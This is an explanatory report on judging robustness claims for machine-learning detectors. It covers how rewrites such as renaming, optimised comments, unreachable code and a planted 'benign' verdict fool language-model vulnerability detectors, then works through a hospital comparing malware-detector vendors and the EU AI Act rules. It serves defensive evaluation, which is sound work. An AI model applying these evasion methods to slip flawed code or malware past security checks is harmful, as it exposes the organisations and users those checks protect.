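High recall means little without knowing how often a detector flags safe code. CodeAstra flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the safe ones, so its flags were essentially uninformative even before any attack. GPT-5-mini did better, but it flagged vulnerable functions only about 19 percentage points more often than safe ones. If 20 of every 1,000 functions in a project were vulnerable, it would flag about 15 of those and about 533 safe ones.

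StarCoder2-15B's 99.04% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model can reach 100% by flagging everything. For example, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* and found that CodeLlama-13B, prompted without further training, flagged every vulnerable function and essentially every safe one.

A detector that flags everything would have a Complete Resistance of 100%, so GPT-5-mini's resistance may partly reflect a general tendency to flag code. However, CodeAstra flagged code even more often and had almost no resistance.

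The false-alarm rate also depends on which safe functions the tester picks. The hardest are patched functions, where a programmer has just fixed the flaw and left the rest much as it was. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained the model Qwen3-8B to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. It wrongly flagged 22.78% of unrelated safe functions but 94.38% of patched ones, so a developer who fixed a flaw would nearly always get the same alarm again. Its recall on the test with patched functions was 97.46%, which a supplier could quote to make the model look excellent.

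Sun and colleagues also ran their attacks on the 500 safe functions and found that every function a model had labelled "benign" kept that label. They take this as a sign that the attacks don't simply scramble the models' answers. But they had designed the attacks to produce the answer "benign", so this result was likely whether or not the models understood the code.

### Did the rewritten functions still work?

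Sun and colleagues used a parser to check rewritten functions from three of the models' tests and found that the rewrite had added no grammatical errors in about 99.5% of them. A function taken out of its project often fails to compile because it refers to things defined elsewhere, so they tested compilation on 1,434 functions that CodeAstra had flagged and that could compile alone. All 1,434 still compiled after the comment, preprocessor and unreachable-code attacks. After renaming, 1,303 (90.9%) compiled, and the other 131 failed because of name clashes with the standard C libraries.

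They say they counted these failures as unsuccessful attacks, but they could identify them only where a function compiled on its own, so some of the renaming successes in the full test may be invalid. This makes little difference to the main result. Renaming fooled GPT-5-mini on 10.62% of the functions it had detected, and all five attacks together fooled it on 44.04%. Even if every renaming success were invalid, the other four attacks would still have fooled it on at least 44.04 − 10.62 = 33.4%, so its Complete Resistance would be at most 66.6%. For StarCoder2-15B, the unused definition alone succeeded 86.83% of the time.

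Nobody ran the altered functions, so the study doesn't prove that they behave like the originals. Given how C works, the comments, unused definitions and unreachable code very likely don't change behavior. The disabled block would become active in a project that switched on the debugging option it refers to, though none of the 5,000 functions mentioned that option. Renaming is the riskiest change because a new name could already refer to something else in the program. Sun and colleagues checked for this within each function, but they didn't have the rest of the project.

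### Five attacks at 30% each

Suppose a supplier reports that five rewrites each fool its detector on 30% of the functions it had flagged. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can try all five may do much better, because only one has to work. If all five work on the same functions, the union (the share of functions on which at least one rewrite works) is 30%. If they overlap as little as possible, the union is 100%, because their 150 successes per 100 functions are enough to cover every function. If they succeed independently, the union is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

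In general:

largest single success rate ≤ union success rate ≤ sum of the success rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

A buyer can calculate this range from a supplier's separate figures, but only a record of which attacks worked on which functions gives the actual union. In Sun and colleagues' test, models with almost the same average had very different unions:

| Attack | GPT-5-mini | StarCoder2-15B | GPT-4o |
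|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 10.6% | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Comment | 18.3% | 4.0% | 65.5% |
| Disabled block | 28.1% | 0.2% | 71.6% |
| Unused definition | 21.6% | 86.8% | 42.4% |
| Unreachable code | 17.6% | 1.6% | 19.1% |
| **Average** | 19.3% | 18.8% | 45.9% |
| **Union** | 44.0% | 87.7% | 87.0% |

StarCoder2-15B has the lowest average of the three but the highest union, because one attack nearly always works against it and the other four nearly always fail. A supplier who left out that one attack could report a union of at most 7.1%.

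If the five attacks succeeded independently, at least one would succeed against GPT-5-mini on 66% of functions. The measured figure is 44%, so the attacks tend to work on the same functions, and some functions are harder to disguise than others.

The union assumes that the attacker can make up to five attempts on each function and see which one succeeds. An automatic check that reports its verdict to every contributor allows this. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback who used the same attack on every function would succeed against GPT-5-mini at most 28.1% of the time, which would leave the model's recall at about 53%.

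### Random and optimised edits

Two comments of the same length can affect a detector very differently. When Sun and colleagues filled a comment with random text, it fooled the detector on 13.2% of the vulnerable functions it had previously detected. Text optimised to produce the answer "benign" fooled it on 91.5%. A supplier who tested only random comments would conclude that the detector resists this family of rewrites 86.8% of the time, when the true figure is at most 8.5%. As with probabilistic robustness for images, testing random changes measures only how well the detector works when nobody is trying to fool it.

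The attacker's resources also matter within a single family. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, renaming succeeded 6% to 7% of the time with names developed on much smaller models, 26.94% with names developed on a medium-sized model, and 92.60% with names developed on the target itself. These attacks all replaced the same variable under the same rules, so a robustness figure for renaming has to be reported with how the tester chose the names.

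GPT-5-mini's relatively good result needs the same caution. OpenAI doesn't release the model's parameters, so Sun and colleagues tested it only with edits developed on other models. Developing the renaming edits on a larger model raised their success rate only from 10.62% to 13.4%, which suggests that GPT-5-mini is harder to fool this way. But they didn't try an attack that queries GPT-5-mini repeatedly and learns from its answers, so the 55.96% isn't evidence of how the model would fare against one.

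### Why other studies report smaller drops

Several studies from 2025 report that rewriting lowers detectors' scores only slightly or moderately. In *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, GPT-4o was the most robust of seven models, with a mean relative change in accuracy of about 4.4%. By contrast, Sun and colleagues fooled a version of GPT-4o released three months earlier on 87% of the functions it had detected. The difference in versions might explain some of this gap, but test design probably explains most of it.

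Wu and colleagues applied six fixed attacks and averaged the changes in accuracy, which can hide an effective attack among ineffective ones. Accuracy also includes safe functions, and it can rise as well as fall. Across four of the attacks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% on C functions and rose by 6.7% on C++ functions, changes that would average to almost zero. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o's result largely reflects its low initial accuracy on the functions used for one attack, which left less room for accuracy to fall.

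Li and colleagues tested restructured control flow, a family of rewrites that Sun and colleagues did not test. They applied four kinds of rewrite to 23,144 functions, changing one position at a time, producing 48,182 versions. The average drop in performance ranged from 1.3% for splitting a compound condition into separate steps to 15.8% for reversing a condition and swapping its two branches. One model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. But these averages don't measure how often an attacker who can try every position would succeed. If a function has ten positions where a rewrite is possible and only one of them fools the detector, the attacker will succeed even though the detector is right on 90% of the versions.

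Changes in two error rates can also offset each other within a single score. Li and colleagues replaced the names in every function with neutral ones such as "VAR0". The detectors missed more vulnerabilities but raised fewer false alarms, so their balanced accuracy fell by just 1% on average. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of safe functions passed. If the first share falls by 10 points and the second rises by 8, balanced accuracy falls by 1 point, although an attacker would care only about the 10-point fall.

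In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) test a detector that first extracts the lines that seem relevant to a possible flaw, then has a language model judge the extract. They applied four fixed rewrites to the extracts rather than to the original code, and describe the detector as robust. An attacker would rewrite the code before submitting it, which could also change the lines that the detector extracts. Even on the extracts, some results are worse than the description suggests. Adding code that never runs lowered recall from 45.0% to 32.5% on one collection, and renaming lowered it from 95.3% to 69.8% on another.

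Fixed rewrites can still have large effects if the test is demanding enough. Lu and colleagues drew on 26 transformations to make each program look as different as possible, and scored ten models on whether they identified the actual cause of the flaw. The average F1 score for this fell from about 53% to 27%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it fell from about 62% to 48%. (The paper gives these drops as "26.7%" and "14.5%", but they are percentage points. The first is a loss of half the original score.)

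Developers often copy vulnerable code from other projects and make small changes without trying to evade a detector. The average drop in detector performance under fixed rewrites is about the right measure for such code, but it understates the risk from someone who picks whichever rewrite evades the detector.

### Why Complete Resistance is an upper bound

As Sun and colleagues point out, Complete Resistance can only fall or stay the same when a tester adds another attack. The same is true of attack-tested accuracy. If the successful rewrites are valid, Complete Resistance is an upper bound on how well the model would resist an attacker who has these five attacks and perhaps others, although Sun and colleagues call it a "lower bound" on security.

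The test left out several attacks that would be easy to add. Moving the comment elsewhere in the file raised its success rate against CodeAstra from 63.1% to 85.2% and against Llama3.1-8B from 42.0% to 74.9%, but only the original position counts towards Complete Resistance. Sun and colleagues also tried a comment containing a ready-made "benign" verdict in the detector's required output format, which fooled the models 55% to 99% of the time. They excluded it because it exploits how the model receives instructions rather than how it understands code, but an attacker has no reason to make that distinction.

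A function can also count as resistant when the detector has found the wrong problem, because the test checks only the label. When Lu and colleagues compared models' explanations with the real causes of flaws in unaltered code, 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on incorrect reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a vulnerable function but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the dangerous one as good practice, so a developer who trusted that report would leave the flaw in place.

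A human reviewer or a program that enforces naming rules might still catch code that fools the model, because the optimised names and comments often look strange. Sun and colleagues didn't test detectors combined with human review or conventional analysis tools. A supplier who relies on such safeguards should measure recall under attack for the whole system, with the same safeguards switched on during the false-alarm test.

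### Retesting after a fix

The simplest defence is to delete comments and preprocessor lines before the detector reads the code. In Sun and colleagues' test, this reduced the success rate of those three attacks to zero, but renaming and unreachable code still worked. Unreachable code alone had succeeded 97.5% of the time when aimed directly at CodeAstra, so blocking those three attacks would leave that model's Complete Resistance at no more than 2.5%. On code that had not been attacked, the deletions raised the number of vulnerable functions Llama3.1-8B detected from 1,552 to 1,685 and its false alarm rate from 16.8% to 18.0%.

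Another defence borrowed voting from randomized smoothing, but used far too few votes to certify anything. The detector classified five copies of each function, each with up to two names changed at random, and returned the majority label. This lowered the success rate of renaming attacks from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama3.1-8B, but only from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra.

Training Llama3.1-8B on attacked functions changed its weaknesses more than it reduced them. Sun and colleagues developed new attacks against the retrained model and measured each one again:

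| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Comment succeeds | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Disabled block succeeds | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused definition succeeds | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Unreachable code succeeds | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Renaming succeeds | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Complete Resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Clean recall | 31.0% | 24.7% |

A supplier who retested a detector only against comments and disabled blocks could truthfully report that almost no attack still succeeds. But with all five attacks, recall rises only from 0.04% to about 1%. Renaming became twice as effective even though it was one of the attacks in the training data, so a supplier can't assume that a detector resists a rewrite just because its designers trained it on that rewrite.

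## Deciding whether a purchase can rest on the figure

Suppose a hospital group wants a malware detector for email attachments and has offers from two vendors. Vendor A offers 97% recall (the share of malicious files flagged) and "91% certified at 128 bytes". Vendor B offers 94% recall and 60% resistance. In B's test, an attacker could apply twelve families of functionality-preserving transformations and make up to 200 queries per file, and the detector still caught 60% of the malicious files it had originally caught.

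A seems to be ahead, with 97 against 94 and 91 against 60. But the 91% and the 60% measure different things. B's two figures multiply to give its recall under attack:

0.94 × 0.60 = 56.4%

A has no recall figure under B's test, and one can't be derived from its certificate. The certificate covers edits of up to 128 bytes, while the most successful attacks on Huang and colleagues' detectors changed thousands or millions. A's recall under B's test could be anything from 0% to 97%, so the two detectors can't be ranked until A is tested the same way. A would need a resistance of 58.1% to match B's recall of 56.4% (0.97 × 0.581 ≈ 0.564).

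### Describe the attacker first

Before comparing brochures, the hospital should write down what its attacker wants, what they can see, what they can change and how many attempts they get. It can then set each item beside the vendors' tests:

| | The hospital's attacker | A's certificate | B's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get working ransomware past the detector | Change the label of any file | Get working malware past the detector |
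| Access | Sees whether the detector blocks a file | Knows everything about the detector | Sees whether the detector blocks a file |
| Permitted changes | Anything that keeps the ransomware working | Any edits of up to 128 bytes | Twelve families of transformations |
| Attempts per file | Depends on how the vendor sells the product | Unlimited | 200 |

The buyer can't rely on the figure if any row of the test is easier for the detector than the real attack. A's certificate is modelled on Huang and colleagues' proof, which holds against an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power, so it is stricter than necessary about access and attempts. But the certificate fails on permitted changes. B's test matches the real attack much better, though it may allow too few attempts.

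The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on where the detector runs. If anyone can buy a copy that works offline, an attacker can test thousands of altered files on it, and the hospital will see only the one that worked. If the detector runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can limit submissions and may notice a customer who sends 200 versions of one program.

Buyers should also check any claim that an attack is too expensive. Sun and colleagues consider optimising edits directly against a 32-billion-parameter code model prohibitive for most attackers. This takes about 20 hours on one data-centre GPU for each family of rewrites. Renting such a GPU costs a few dollars an hour, so a criminal group could easily afford the attack.

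### Ask for what is missing

The hospital should ask A for:

- the result of B's test, or permission to run it
- the certified share of malicious files alone, since the 91% also counts harmless ones
- the certifier's settings, including the number of copies per file and the error probability

and B for:

- the list of transformations, with the date of its last update
- whether the attacker could combine transformations, and whether the attack targeted B's own detector
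- the share of altered files that still worked
- the success rate after 1, 10, 50 and 200 queries, which gives some idea of what more attempts would achieve
- the number of files in the test

A vendor may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact code its testers used. But it can share these details with an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. If it won't do that, the buyer should treat the figure as missing.

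### How much a small test can show

Vendors sometimes report that an attack never succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Files tested, with no successful attack | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
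|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success in 100 files raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%.

These limits assume that the files are a random sample of the malware the buyer will face. Test collections often contain many near-copies of the same program. If 500 files are 50 programs with ten near-identical versions each, the test may provide little more information than a test of 50 files, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 5.8%. The buyer should ask how many malware families the files came from. The limits also apply only to the attack used in the test.

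B's 56.4% also has a margin of error. If B tested 1,000 malicious files and still caught 564 of them, its true recall under that attack is probably between 53% and 59%. If it tested 100 and caught 56, the range is 46% to 66%, which is too wide to be much use in a comparison.

Testing more files doesn't remove the variation between runs of the same attack. When an attack optimises its edits, its success rate depends on random choices and on the examples used to develop it. Sun and colleagues ran their renaming attack on Llama3.1-8B three times, developing it on a different set of functions each time. The success rate averaged 31.1%, with a spread of 11.3 percentage points. The model had originally detected 1,552 functions, so sampling error would account for only about 2 points. Their main results use a single run, in which renaming succeeded 43.5% of the time. A vendor that runs an attack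 once may get a lucky result, so the buyer should ask for several runs and the share of files that survived all of them.

### False alarms at the deployed threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold increases recall and usually resistance, but also false alarms. The figures for all three have to come from the threshold the vendor will install.

Suppose that A wrongly flags 1% of harmless files and B wrongly flags 0.1%. The hospital receives 10,000 harmless attachments and five malicious ones a day:

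| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught per day, before any attack | 4.85 | 4.70 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 5% | 32% |

A catches about one more malicious file a week than B but raises roughly 600 more false alarms. If staff respond by ignoring alarms, the hospital may be worse off with A.

If half the test files were malware, more than 99% of B's alarms would be correct. McFadden and colleagues keep malware at about 10% of their test files because unrealistic proportions can substantially inflate a detector's measured performance. Even 10% is far above the hospital's rate, so the hospital should calculate the share of correct alarms from its own traffic.

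A tester needs a large sample to establish a low false-alarm rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless files without a single false alarm. The hospital can collect these from its own old attachments, which are also the files it most wants the detector not to flag.

### Abstentions and computing cost

Like other smoothed classifiers, Huang and colleagues' detector sometimes abstains, and A's may do the same.

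Suppose A ran its detector on 1,000 malicious files. It flagged 873, passed 27 as harmless and abstained on 100. Leaving out the abstentions gives a recall of 873/900 = 97%. If the product delivers those 100 files to staff, recall is 87.3%. If the product blocks them, recall is 97.3%, but it will also block every harmless file on which the detector abstains, and the vendor has to count those as false alarms. The attack test needs to count abstentions the same way, because if the product delivers undecided files, an attacker only has to make the detector abstain.

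A smoothed detector also takes more computation to run. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, each copy contains only 0.5% of the file, but 4,000 copies together contain about 20 times as many bytes as the original, and each run of the model adds some overhead. The buyer should ask how long one decision takes on the hardware it will use, including for the largest files.

A vendor could save time by using fewer copies in the product than in the test. If A's detector works like Huang and colleagues', with the same deletion rate and 95% confidence, 100 copies aren't enough to certify any file at 128 bytes. Even when all 100 votes agree, the largest radius is

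⌊ log(1.5 − 0.05^(1/100)) / log 0.995 ⌋ = 126 bytes

The product would have a certified accuracy of 0% at 128 bytes, although the brochure's 91% was correct for the version with more copies.

### Does the product match the tested model?

A product usually processes a file in several steps before its model reads it. It may open compressed archives, skip files above a certain size or approve anything with a trusted digital signature. Each step can invalidate a figure that applies to the model alone.

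If A's product opens an archive before classifying its contents, changing one byte of the archive can change thousands of bytes in the unpacked program. A 128-byte certificate for the unpacked program therefore doesn't cover 128 edits to the archive. If the product skips files above 20 MB, an attacker can evade it by padding the malware to 21 MB, regardless of how the model would have classified the file.

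For these reasons, the test should start with the file as it arrives and end with the product's decision to deliver or block it. The vendor should also give the version number, the settings and a cryptographic hash of the tested model, which is a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. To check this quickly, the hospital can ask for 50 of the vendor's test files with their recorded verdicts and run them through the delivered product. If the verdicts differ by more than the detector's own randomness can explain, the vendor tested something other than the delivered product.

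### Run or commission the test

If no one has run B's test on A, the hospital can ask an independent laboratory to run it on both products. The hospital should first check that the licences allow this, since some restrict testing or publishing the results.

The laboratory should start with the same malicious files for both detectors, preferably recent ones that neither vendor has used in training. It has to develop the attack separately for each detector, with the same transformations and query limit for both. It should leave a few transformations off the list given to the vendors.

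With 500 files and 200 queries each, the laboratory may need up to 100,000 decisions from each detector. That takes under three hours at a tenth of a second per decision, but almost six days at five seconds. If A is that slow, the laboratory can run several copies at once. It shouldn't reduce A's query limit, because that would make A look harder to attack.

Each detector's result is the share of all 500 malicious files that it still catches, with files it missed from the start counted as misses. If the two results came from separate samples of 500, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. Using the same files usually makes the comparison more precise because the laboratory can examine the files on which the detectors disagree. Suppose A alone catches 70 files and B alone catches 50. A leads by four points, but two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this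 uneven about 8% of the time.

Suppose instead that A's resistance turns out to be 70%. Its recall under attack is then 67.9%, and A catches more malware than B with or without an attack, so the choice comes down to false alarms and cost. If A's resistance is 40%, its recall under attack is only 38.8%. A still catches 3 points more of the unaltered malware, but it catches 17.6 points less of the altered malware. B is the better detector if attackers alter more than a share s of the malware the hospital receives, where

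s = 3 / (3 + 17.6) = 15%

The hospital probably can't measure this share precisely, but it may be able to tell whether the share is closer to 2% or 50%. Ransomware groups that choose their victims are more likely to prepare files for a particular detector than criminals who send the same file to a million addresses.

### When to test again

A robustness figure expires when either the detector or the attacker changes, and McFadden and colleagues found that even a routine update can undo much of a defence. The hospital should require a new test after:

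- an update to the model, its threshold or its preprocessing
- the release of an attack tool that works on this kind of detector
- an incident in which malware got past the detector using a transformation outside the test
- a fixed period, such as a year, if nothing else has prompted one

Some vendors update their models every day, and a full test each time isn't practical. An alternative is to replay a stored set of altered files after each update and run the full attack every few months. A drop in the replay results is a clear warning, but stable results are weak evidence that the model is still robust, since a real attacker would adapt to the new version.

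The contract can require the vendor to announce major updates in advance and permit testing, and it can let the hospital leave if recall under attack falls below an agreed level. That level should allow for chance. If the hospital tests 500 fresh files each time, a fall from 56% to 53% could easily be noise, but a fall to 45% almost certainly isn't. The hospital should keep the files and some of the transformations secret from the vendor, which could otherwise train its detector to pass.

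### What the law and official standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, such as remote biometric identification. It probably doesn't apply to the hospital's malware detector. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The article is still relevant to buyers of other systems, and vendors may cite it.

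The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no radius, list of transformations, attempt budget or minimum score. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system, so a buyer of a high-risk system will have a legal basis for asking for this information.

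In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, "robustness" mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider may achieve it with backup systems. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, calling for measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A vendor could therefore describe its product as robust under the Act because it has a backup server. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms to machine-learning research. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

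These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

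More detailed rules are supposed to come from harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first standard to be cited was EN 18286, in October 2026. This standard covers quality management, so complying with it is not evidence that a detector withstands attacks.

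The most important standard here, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is still a draft. It covers the cybersecurity of every kind of high-risk AI system, from face recognition to text generators, so no single radius or list of transformations would suit them all. Its section on testing deals with much the same points as the hospital's procedure, including which attacks are relevant, what the attacker knows, what counts as a pass and when to test again. The draft offers no guarantee against every attack. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

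The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. Malware with two megabytes of added code doesn't fit that definition, although Article 15's wording doesn't limit the size of the change. The malware would fit the draft's separate definition of model evasion, which doesn't mention size. A buyer who relies on the standard should therefore ask for tests of model evasion as well as adversarial examples.

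CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC have decided to skip the final vote when the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome. In that case, they will leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If this happens with prEN 18282, the published text may be close to the May 2026 draft.

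International documents also leave the choice of attacker to the user. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks among the published standards. Part 2 gives a method for selecting and applying formal proofs of robustness, so a vendor that cites it still has to state its perturbation set. NIST AI 100-2 (2025), from the US standards institute, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences that gives buyers and vendors a shared vocabulary for an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but it doesn't set a pass mark. For security products, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, has a protocol that mainly covers how testers and vendors should conduct a test and what they should disclose, so the buyer still has to supply the list of transformations.

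### What a usable robustness claim contains

The hospital can send vendors this list as a form to fill in. The right-hand column shows what B might enter:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2, with the model's hash and all preprocessing switched on |
| Attacker's goal | Get working malware past the detector |
| Attacker's access | Sees only whether the product blocks a file |
| Permitted changes | Twelve families of transformations in any combination; list attached, updated August 2026 |
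| Radius, if any | None (otherwise the number, unit, distance measure and permitted edits) |
| Attempt budget | 200 queries per file; results also given for 1, 10 and 50 |
| Type of evidence | Attack-tested (if certified, the certifier, number of samples and error probability) |
| Attack method | Name and version; developed against this detector; three runs |
| Test files | 1,000 malicious files from 140 families, all newer than the training data |
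| Clean recall | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |
| Recall under attack | 564 of 1,000 (56.4%; 95% confidence interval 53% to 59%) |
| False alarms at the deployed threshold | 20 of 20,000 harmless files (0.1%) |
| Validity of altered files | All passed a structure check; 97 of 100 sampled files still worked in a sandbox |
| Abstentions | None; the product blocks any file it can't read, and the test counts these as flagged |
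| Cost per decision | 0.1 seconds on an ordinary office computer |
| Tester and date | Independent laboratory, September 2026 |
| Valid until | The next change to the model, threshold or preprocessing, or September 2027 |
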